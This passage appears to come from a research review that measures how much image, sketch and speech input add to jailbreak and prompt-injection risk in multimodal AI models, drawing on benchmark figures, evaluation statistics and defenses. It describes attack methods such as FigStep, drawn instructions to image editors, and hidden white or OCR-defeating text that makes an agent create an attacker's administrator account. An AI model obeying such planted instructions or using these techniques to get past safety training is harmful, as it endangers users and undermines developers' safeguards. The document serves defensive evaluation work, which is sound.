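The control round should allow requests to vary as much as the image round does. Over 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded much more often than exact repeats, so a control round that only resends the same text would make images look more dangerous than they are.

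Equal numbers of attempts don't always represent equal effort, either. Combining the random changes with another jailbreak technique cut the number of text attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. A fair test uses comparably good attack methods for both inputs, as well as the same number of attempts.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Graders often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In the study by Ford and colleagues, agreement between raters was 65.7% overall and only 49.6% for Qwen Omni's answers. AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is reported as 0.974 in the paper's main text and 0.874 in its appendix. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because 0.974 is also the appendix's value for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in English alone. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure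 of agreement, was 0.533. The researchers attribute the low alpha to the large share of harmless answers, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

The rule for combining ratings can matter even more. Suppose each of nine raters independently mislabels 3% of harmless answers as harmful. If one harmful rating is enough to count the attack as a success, 24% of harmless answers will count as successes. If the rule requires a majority, almost none will.

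Automatic graders have a similar problem when there are many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then with 1,000 attempts per goal it will report a false success on 63% of the goals the attacker never reached. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader and then reviewed every flagged answer by hand. The review removed the false successes, but the algorithm had already stopped trying those requests, so the final success rates for some models may be too low.

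Such errors can make the two inputs look different when they are not. The same graders should therefore judge the answers from both, without knowing which input produced each answer.

### When no attack succeeds

According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That does not mean the true success rate is zero. If each scenario has a chance $p$ of a successful attack, the chance of 129 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{129}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound:

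$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 0.023$$

If the true success rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would still find no successes one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives almost the same rate. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and typical of what real attackers would try, which is hard to guarantee.

An indirect prompt injection that succeeds 2.3% of the time can still do a lot of damage, because the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and about 23 of their assistants would follow the instruction.

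The same calculation applies to added exposure. If adding images lets attackers reach no new goals in a test of 100, the true figure could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 goals. More attempts at the same 100 goals would not lower it, because the uncertainty is about goals outside the test. Small positive results are just as imprecise. If four goals out of 100 are clearly attributable to images, the 95% confidence interval for the added exposure is about 1% to 10%.

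### Attackers who learn

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's pre-release tests, warns that fixed lists of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Anthropic therefore tests coding agents and agents that operate a computer's screen with adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks after seeing how the model responds. The coding attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that trains on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target system's details and risk detection with every attempt.

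Its browser test is less demanding because testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones. A newer model may resist those attacks but still be vulnerable to attacks developed against it directly.

An attacking program trained mostly on text may do badly with images because it lacks practice, and a tester could mistake this for strength in the model. The test should therefore compare two attackers with similar preparation and the same total budget. One should be able to use text, an image or both on each attempt, while the control attacker uses only text.

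The test should allow about as many attempts as a real attacker would get. A jailbreaker with an account may make thousands of attempts, but someone who emails a malicious invoice may get only a few. Added exposure measured over 10,000 attempts is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the invoice.

### What developers publish

In early 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing numbers on prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI's example of an attack email that worked half the time covers only one attack and one user request.

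In a coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. A developer who published only the first-attempt rate would have hidden most of the risk posed by a persistent attacker, and publishing only the coding result would have hidden all of it.

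Anthropic's newest general model is Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new model's system card also covers prompt injection, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes. The following figures are for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and two other Claude models. They come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with two government institutes and several developers, and show how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

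| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These rates depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the model's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder, but the later system card put it at 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also began to require external testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which detect risky requests and can pass them to an older model. The new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase.

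Comparisons between developers have further problems. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such protections. It also chose attacks that had worked on many models in public competitions. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in those competitions, because participants tailored attacks to them and they tend to score worse. The comparison also has no results for Qwen 3.8 on the tests that involve operating a screen.

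### Reading a screen and writing code

For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when the agent operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An agent that operates a screen usually sees it as a series of pictures, but the gap between 4.1% and 0.3% doesn't isolate the effect of image input, because the agents differ in much more than modality.

Coding agents and screen agents have different jobs and encounter attacks in different places. A coding agent may find a malicious instruction in a file or a program's output, while a screen agent may find one in any window it opens. A screen agent can also click on almost anything a person could, so an attacker can aim for different actions. The benchmark has only 37 scenarios across three environments, so a few unusually easy ones could noticeably raise one environment's attack success rate.

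The agents did not always use the same model. A classifier sent the request to the older Opus 4.8 in about half of the coding runs, but in fewer than 10% of runs in the other two environments. This probably does not explain the gap, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. With so few successes, though, the true attack success rates for the two models could still differ considerably.

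To isolate the effect of images, a tester would keep the task, tools and model the same and change only the format of the content. The assistant from the earlier example could receive the supplier's invoice as text in some runs and as a picture in others, with the same malicious instruction each time. A second set of text runs would serve as the control. Some differences would remain, such as hidden words that reach the model only through extracted text, but these come from the inputs themselves and belong in the measurement.

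## How much do images and sketches add?

Several research groups have compared harmful requests in text with similar requests that use pictures, and their results vary widely. In one comparison, GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of text requests but only 57% of requests with a picture. In another, some models refused more often when given a picture. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers put in the picture and what they left in the typed prompt.

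### Four ways to attack through a picture

The simplest attack is to write the harmful request in the picture. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) describes FigStep, a common test attack that puts the request in the picture, reworded as a list, and pairs it with a harmless, generic typed prompt. A filter that checks only the typed prompt will miss the request. Optical character recognition (OCR) can extract the words from the picture so that an ordinary text filter can check them. A later version, FigStep-Pro, gets around OCR by splitting the key words across several small pictures.

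An attacker can instead alter the pixels of an ordinary-looking picture until the encoder produces vectors that make the model comply. The large number of values in an image matters most for this kind of attack. None of the comparisons below includes this method, so they may understate what an expert could do with images.

The picture can also be harmful in itself. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a dangerous activity and ask only for the steps involved. The typed question is harmless without the photograph, but a filter that examines pictures might flag the photograph.

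Attacks that split the content between the picture and the text are harder to catch. *COMIC* (Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as a request to summarize a highlighted phrase or follow step 3 of a diagram. The typed words and most of the picture are harmless, and the request becomes harmful only when the model connects the two. A filter that rates the picture and prompt as a whole may miss the harm. Oaphy and colleagues built a filter that identifies the requested action and the part of the picture it applies to, then judges them together. This filter cut FigStep's success rate to nearly zero on four open models. It also blocks any request whose picture it cannot read reliably, so it may block some harmless ones.

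### Why safety training on text may not carry over

Many multimodal models consist of an image encoder attached to a language model that developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. These models typically get little additional safety training because harmful examples that combine pictures and text are harder to collect than harmful text, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026). If a model complies with a harmful request that includes a picture, it might have lost its ability to refuse, or it might still have that ability but the picture doesn't trigger it.

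Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, found evidence for the second explanation in four open models. They compared a model's internal vectors for harmless text with its vectors for harmful text that it refused, which gave them a direction associated with refusal. When they pushed the vectors for 50 harmless requests with pictures in that direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of the requests. A push of the same size in the opposite direction or an unrelated one produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. The refusal mechanism learned from text therefore still works when a picture is present.

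Harmful requests with pictures often fail to activate a model's refusal mechanism. For Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests crossed the estimated threshold for refusal, but only 43% of the versions with pictures did. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 89% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to move harmful picture requests past the threshold, which raised the average refusal rate for such requests to 99% and reduced general performance by less than 2%.

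Pictures can also push a model toward refusing harmless inputs. D'Incà and colleagues found that the vectors for harmless and harmful pictures both pointed partly in the refusal direction. When they strengthened that direction in one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of harmless inputs. Subtracting the average effect of meaningless, randomly colored pictures made it easier to tell harmful pictures from harmless ones. Adding a picture therefore has an effect separate from that of its content, which may explain why some models become stricter.

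Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the individual neurons responsible for refusal in ten open models. They found 48 to 130 per model using harmful text, but at most nine using harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of harmful typed requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and refusals of neutral questions paired with harmful pictures by 20 points. Disabling the picture neurons had no consistent effect. These models therefore seem to refuse harmful pictures largely through what they learned from text. Li and colleagues examined only the language model, so they may have missed safety mechanisms in the encoder.

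### Evidence that pictures weaken refusal

Zhang and colleagues also measured refusal directly, using 972 harmful requests from the public benchmark MM-SafetyBench. Each request has a text-only version and one that combines text with a picture.

| Model | Refused in text | Refused with picture | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |
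| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| LLaVA | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |

The paper gives the falls as percentages, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31% fewer requests and Gemini-3-Flash 32% fewer.

A model might refuse picture versions of harmful requests less often simply because they are vaguer. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the intent of the two versions of each request, and the models judged it to be the same in 97% and 98% of pairs. This shows that a model can recognize the shared intent when comparing both versions, but not that it recognizes the intent from the picture version alone.

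The second check addresses that gap, but only for the four open models. GPT-5.4-mini read answers the models had given to harmful picture requests and found that 83% to 98% of them, depending on the model, dealt with the harmful intent at least partly. Lost meaning therefore cannot explain most of the fall in refusals in those models. However, only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request, so a fall in refusals overstates the increase in useful harmful answers.

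The refusal rates also allow a rough estimate of added exposure. GPT-5.4-mini let through 17% of the requests in text and 43% with pictures. The share that got through only with a picture must therefore be between 26%, if everything that worked in text also worked with a picture, and 43%, if there was no overlap. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt in text. Suppose each request has a fixed chance $p$ of getting through in text and $q$ with a picture. An attacker who tries once in each format then has an advantage over one who tries twice in text, equal to the average over all requests of

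$$(1-p)(q-p)$$

The first factor is the chance that the first text attempt fails. The second is the gain from using a picture instead of text for the next attempt. Given the published rates, the smallest possible average is about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 9 for Gemini-3-Flash, so a simple retry in text would not close the gap. Many retries or cleverer wording might. Best-of-N Jailbreaking, by Hughes and colleagues, shows how much repeated attempts can achieve in text alone.

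Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 100 FigStep requests, either typed or written in a picture. Each prompt included a typed warning that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse.

| Model | Attack success rate by request, typed | Attack success rate by request, in a picture |
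|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The warning accounts for much of the largest gap. Without it, attacks on LLaVA-CoT succeeded 55.6% of the time in text and 70.1% with pictures, a gap of 14.5 points instead of 51.5. The warning was very effective against typed requests but much less effective against pictures. LLaVA-CoT also ran without its multimodal reasoning mode when it had no picture, so the text and picture conditions differ in more than format. The gap for R1-OneVision is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples.

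Yousaf and colleagues tried five other warnings, one of which told the model to treat words in a picture exactly as if the user had typed them. Even with the best warning for each model, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time on LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% on R1-OneVision. Further training worked much better, cutting LLaVA-CoT's average attack success rate on two benchmarks from 58.1% to 1.7%. But the model then rejected 55.9% of harmless requests, up from 30.7%. Defending a model that accepts images may therefore make it less useful to ordinary users.

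Kumar and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI reported the highest success rates. They tested simple attacks on seven models with 1,900 prompts, using pictures for four models and sound for the other three. FigStep-Pro succeeded on up to 89% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics with Meta's Llama 4 models, which rarely complied with the same requests in plain text. On general harmful requests, its success rate was at most 40.8%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were much more resistant, with peak success rates of 17% to 24% on the CBRN requests.

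The 89% is thus the maximum over several attacks, topics and models, all of them now old. The comparison also favors pictures, because Kumar and colleagues disguised the requests in the pictures but not in the text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* includes a fairer comparison, in which the attacker encodes the request in symbols and supplies a key. On Claude Haiku 4.5, this worked 40.9% of the time with pictures as symbols and 10.7% of the time with an equivalent text cipher.

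### Evidence against a uniform cost

Li and colleagues varied the picture and the typed question separately. They took 472 harmful requests and combined three kinds of typed question with eight picture conditions, including no picture, a blank one, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture and the request written out as an image. That gave about 11,300 tests for each of ten open models. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

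| Model | Harmful request typed, no picture | Same, with ordinary photo | Same, with harmful picture | Request only in picture, neutral typed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 61.7% |

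When the harmful request stayed in the typed prompt, adding a harmful picture lowered the refusal rate by an average of only 1.7 points across the ten models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V refused clearly less often, but Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any picture, even a blank one. When the request appeared only as writing in the picture, the refusal rate was 5.1 points lower on average than for the typed request, though it was higher for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B.

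A model that refuses more often is not necessarily better at recognizing harm. Adding an unrelated, ordinary photograph to a harmless typed question raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 6.1% to 37.1% and Gemma-4-31B's from 1.8% to 19.2%. D'Incà and colleagues likewise found that pictures can push a model toward refusal regardless of what they show.

Results varied most for harmful pictures without harmful words. When the typed question neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Not every answer is a failure, since a model may describe something harmless that the picture also shows.

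*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) also found no general weakness to pictures, but it studied ordinary errors, not refusals. It tested how well four open models locate objects in photographs. A search program altered the picture, the typed instruction or both to make the model fail with as little change as possible. Altering only the picture was never significantly more effective than the alternatives. On photographs of a single object, it made Qwen3-VL locate the object wrongly in 4% of cases, compared with 43% for altering only the text and 53% for altering both.

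This is weak evidence about attacks on a model's safety training. The image changes, such as blur, fog and compression, reduce the information available to the model but don't hide a request in the image. Some of the text changes replaced the object's name with a synonym or a similar-sounding phrase, which can change the task itself. Several comparisons also had few usable photographs. InternVL, for example, failed on 89% of the driving scenes before anyone altered them. With so little data, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

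When the program could alter both inputs, it needed significantly smaller changes to the text in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type. A second input may therefore let an attacker make each part of an attack less conspicuous, even if the overall success rate stays the same.

Difficulty reading text in images can also protect a model from attack. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a contest held that year in which one team put much of its attack text into pictures and did badly. The paper attributes this to the model's weaker understanding of text in images, and the team improved its results by moving some of the text into the typed prompt. This protection will presumably fade as models get better at reading images.

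### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes them easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that its refusal rate fell by 32 points with pictures. Li and colleagues found that it fell by 14 points when a harmful picture accompanied the typed request, and by 12 when the request appeared only as writing in the picture. Nearly four in five of Li and colleagues' requests came from the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, so neither the model nor the source of the requests explains the difference.

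The choice of requests probably explains part of it. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of their ten models refused when given as plain text. This removes most borderline requests, for which a small shift in a model's internal vectors is most likely to turn refusal into compliance. Their results apply to blatantly harmful requests, but an attacker can also make borderline ones.

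Pictures also help the attacker more when they replace some of the incriminating words in a request. A model that has learned to refuse harmful text will usually refuse a harmful typed request whatever picture comes with it. The near-equal averages in Ford and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because in most of their scenarios the picture was harmless and the harmful request was in the text.

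Graders add further noise. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests requests presented as three-panel comics, using 1,167 templates, and compares automatic graders with human ones on 2,869 answers. The automatic graders were fairly reliable on clearly harmful answers, but on harmless but sensitive material their majority vote had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 42%. These error rates are as large as most of the effects in this section.

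A developer therefore cannot look up a single figure for the risk that images add. The most relevant figure would come from a test in which the picture carries part of the harmful content, the text attacker has equally good disguises, and the requests include borderline cases, but none of these studies meets all three conditions. The evidence still supports a real added risk for models whose safety training is mainly in text, and the results for Gemma-4-31B suggest that written words in pictures can add almost none.

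### Sketches, diagrams and marks

A sketch can contain written words, a diagram or marks that point at something. The best evidence on marks comes from image editors, which alter a picture according to an instruction. Some now accept instructions drawn on the picture itself, such as a circle around an object with an arrow to a note about what should replace it.

In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful requests get past an image editor's safeguards more easily when they are drawn on the picture. Their benchmark has 1,054 marked pictures in 15 categories of harm, including forged evidence and tampering with copyright marks. For about a fifth of the pictures, they compared typing the instruction with drawing it on the picture and typing nothing. The first pair of columns below shows how often the request got past the safeguards. The second pair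 shows how often it also produced a valid edit with a harm rating of at least 4 out of 5.

| Editor | Got past, typed | Got past, drawn | Seriously harmful, typed | Seriously harmful, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

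Drawn instructions helped attackers most against the two editors that defended better against typed ones. For GPT Image 1.5, drawing the instructions raised the rate of seriously harmful edits by 12 points, about half as much as it raised the rate of requests that got past the safeguards. The other two editors already accepted most typed requests and sometimes misunderstood the drawings. Better vision could therefore increase the risk from drawn instructions unless developers improve the safeguards at the same time.

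Both versions of the test included a picture, so the difference between them measures the effect of moving the instruction, not of accepting pictures. The marks included written notes as well as arrows and shapes, so the totals don't show whether an arrow alone would work as well as words.

Hou and colleagues' defense asks the model to describe in words whether the requested edit would be safe before making it. On a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit with no other safeguard, this lowered the share of requests that got through from 100% to 66.9%. In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless edits, the method detected 75% of the attacks, but only about half when the model had to decide without reasoning first. The researchers argue that the description turns a visual attack back into a textual one, which the model is better at refusing.

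Diagrams work similarly. *FC-Attack* (2025) automatically converts harmful requests into flowcharts, pairs them with harmless typed prompts, and reports higher success rates than other image jailbreaks on several models. Handwriting seems to make little difference. In tests by Li and colleagues, switching the text in the picture from a standard font to a handwritten style changed the refusal rate by at most 3.4 points, though the typed prompt also contained the harmful request. A program produced both the flowcharts and the handwriting, so neither result is strong evidence about rough drawings made by people.

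No published test appears to compare a sketch canvas with image upload, so the difference has to be inferred from how each is built. A canvas that sends only pen strokes avoids the image parser. It is also a poor route for indirect prompt injection, because a stranger's picture can enter the canvas only if the user copies it or the app allows imported backgrounds.

The model itself gets less protection. The encoder still receives a picture, so a user can write a forbidden request on the canvas or draw it as a diagram. Photographs and finely adjusted pixels are harder to produce with a pen, but an attacker with a modified app could approximate almost any picture by sending many thousands of tiny strokes. The developer would therefore need to limit the number and detail of the strokes.

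How much a canvas enlarges the attack surface also depends on what the assistant already accepts. Adding a canvas to a text-only assistant exposes it to most of the attacks that use words and diagrams in pictures. If the assistant already accepts uploads, a canvas should add very little, because a user can draw the same sketch in another program and upload it, unless the app gives marks on the canvas more authority than the contents of an uploaded file. A tester could measure these differences by giving the same goals and number of attempts to an attacker who types, one who draws on the canvas and one who uploads the same drawings.

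### Instructions from strangers

All the attacks described so far come from the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the picture comes from someone else, and the attacker benefits if neither the user nor a filter notices the instruction in it.

The InkJect attack, which the AI security company DeepKeep demonstrated in July 2026, exploits the difference between what OCR software and a model can read. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes two versions. One uses white or nearly white text on a white background, so the picture looks blank to a person. The other rotates or distorts the text until OCR returns nonsense or nothing. A filter that checks the extracted text for suspicious instructions then finds none, but the model can still read the instruction.

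In DeepKeep's scenario, a user asks an agent to set up a website, and one of the project's pictures contains the hidden instruction. The agent builds the site and also creates an administrator account with a login the attacker chose. DeepKeep says that both versions worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that the models would have refused the same commands in plain text.

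If that is right, the pictures gave the attacker something that text did not, which is what added exposure measures. But Antipov gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so "worked on all four models" could mean every time or once in a hundred attempts. DeepKeep also sells protection against such attacks. A paired test with many attempts, run with and without the OCR filter, would show how much of the effect comes from the model's response to pictures and how much from the filter's failure to read them.

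The two causes call for different remedies. A better filter could use a model that reads pictures as well as the agent does, and Oaphy and colleagues' rule of blocking whatever the filter cannot read would also help against distorted text. That rule might not help against white text, because a filter that finds no words may treat the picture as blank. Requiring the user's confirmation before the agent creates an administrator account would work in both cases, because it does not depend on detecting the instruction.

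## How much do speech and other sound add?

Besides its words, a spoken request has a speed, an accent, a tone of voice and a waveform, the exact pattern of vibration that reaches the microphone. A spoken-text attack reads aloud a prompt that already works when typed, while a sound-only attack depends on something a transcript would leave out, such as a change of speed or a tiny adjustment to the waveform.

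A user who can type gains little from reading the same prompt aloud. Attacks read aloud matter more when an assistant takes input only through a microphone, or when the person speaking is not the user.

### The alignment curse

Developers train native multimodal models to represent a sentence similarly whether it is typed or spoken. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Curse* that such a model should also respond to a spoken jailbreak much as it does to a typed one, and they prove a limit on how far the two responses can differ.

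The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Let $z$ be the internal representation that a model forms of a prompt. Spoken prompts produce each $z$ with probability $P_{audio}(z)$, and typed versions of the same prompts produce it with probability $P_{text}(z)$. The divergence is the average, over spoken prompts, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

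$$KL = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{audio}}\left[\log \frac{P_{audio}(z)}{P_{text}(z)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose typed prompts produce 100 representations equally often, and spoken prompts produce only 50 of them, also equally often. Each of those 50 is then twice as likely in speech as in typing, and the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

If the divergence is at most $d$, then

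$$\left|P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{spoken}) - P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{typed})\right| \le \sqrt{d/2}$$

The proof uses the fact that the rest of the model works only from $z$. Each $z$ therefore leads to an unsafe answer with some fixed probability, and the overall chance of an unsafe answer is an average of those probabilities. Two such averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{d/2}$.

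With $d = 0.02$, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so a jailbreak that works 80% of the time when typed must work between 70% and 90% of the time when spoken. With $d = 2$, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Chen, Yu and colleagues estimated $d$ for two models and three text jailbreaks. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for strategies that work and reuses them, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing computer code. The scores below are the average harmfulness of the answers over 100 requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same limit applies to these scores, even though they are not shares of successful attacks.

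| Model | Jailbreak | Estimated $d$ | Largest difference allowed | Score, typed | Score, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
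| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The scores stay within the theorem's limit wherever it sets one. InteractiveOmni represents speech and text quite differently, and its answers to spoken jailbreaks were much less harmful. ReNeLLM is probably less effective in speech because its code relies on symbols and line breaks that a synthetic voice drops or garbles.

The estimates of $d$ may be too low because the researchers first compressed each representation to 15 numbers, and compression can reduce the divergence but never increase it. The true limits could therefore be looser than those in the table.

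The theorem also helps defenders, because a well-aligned model that refuses a typed request will usually refuse the same request when it is spoken. This protection does not cover sounds that an attacker has designed to produce representations unlike those of any typed prompt.

### Reading text aloud compared with attacks made for sound

Chen, Yu and colleagues also compared spoken text with four attacks made for audio. One spells out a harmful word letter by letter, and another spreads the request across a recorded dialogue. Both also need a typed prompt. A third puts the request in a short spoken story, and the fourth edits a recording's accent, speed, background noise and emphasis. These are the average harmfulness scores on five models, including GPT-4o's audio version:

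| Attack | Typed | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Spelled-out word | – | 0.62 |
| Dialogue | – | 0.62 |
| Spoken story | – | 0.24 |
| Edited recording | – | 0.23 |

All three jailbreaks scored higher when typed than any attack did with sound, so on average an attacker who can type has little reason to prefer speech. However, these averages do not measure how much exposure sound adds.

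To simulate an attacker who can only speak, the researchers developed jailbreaks on one model, Qwen3-Omni, and played them to the other four. Among the text methods read aloud, PAP scored 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the spoken story and 0.21 for edited recordings. The comparison favors the text methods, because the researchers kept only text prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and did not filter the story or the edits this way. The text methods could also try 20 or more versions of a prompt, while the story had three versions and the edited recording had ten.

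These results show that reading a good text jailbreak aloud is a strong attack, and testers should include it. But they are too limited to show that sound-only attacks are weak. Only the edited recording relies mainly on sound, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that random edits of this sort are far more successful when the attacker can make more attempts.

### Plain requests, accents and noise

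*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 1,400 harmful requests in a single synthetic voice. It excluded answers in which the model had misunderstood the request. By its measure, safety was about 31% worse with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4-Multimodal.

These are relative changes, so the absolute difference may be small. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 11.4% of spoken requests and Phi-4-Multimodal to 9.9%. If the relative changes refer to those rates, the typed rates would be about 8.7% and 8.1%, or two to three points lower. Gaps of that size are compatible with the nearly equal scores for plain requests in *The Alignment Curse*.

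Aloufi and colleagues also found that the severity of the models' answers changed with the accent and emotion of the voice, even when the words stayed the same. Across accents, Phi-4-Multimodal's answers differed most in severity between African accents and English or American ones, and Qwen2-Audio's between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. The researchers studied these gaps as a fairness problem, but an attacker could exploit them by choosing a voice.

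Deliberate noise had less effect. The researchers calculated small waveform changes that disrupt a separate speech recognizer, then played the altered recordings to Qwen2-Audio. Its answers became shorter but kept most of their meaning. The researchers designed this noise only to disrupt the model, so the result is weak evidence about attacks meant to produce a particular answer.

### The same instruction typed, spoken and shown

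*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* comes closer to a paired test. The attacker picks a wrong answer to a question about a video and states it in the typed prompt, in speech added to the soundtrack, or in writing on the screen. Success means that the model gives that answer. These are the attack success rates by question on WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark:

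| Model | No attack | Typed | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

The strongest channel varies by model, but it is never speech. The same is true on both halves of a second benchmark, where the models name objects in a video. Speech can still add exposure by reinforcing another channel. On questions about a video's sound, speech alone redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash on 6.7% of questions, on-screen text alone on 12.2%, and the two together on 17.7%.

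The study measures how often attacks steer a model toward wrong answers, so its rates do not apply to jailbreaks. But it shows that a model can respond to speech that people miss. At the lowest volume tested, listeners did not notice the added voice in 77% of ratings, yet it raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's attack success rate from 18.3% to 21.9%.

### Bystanders

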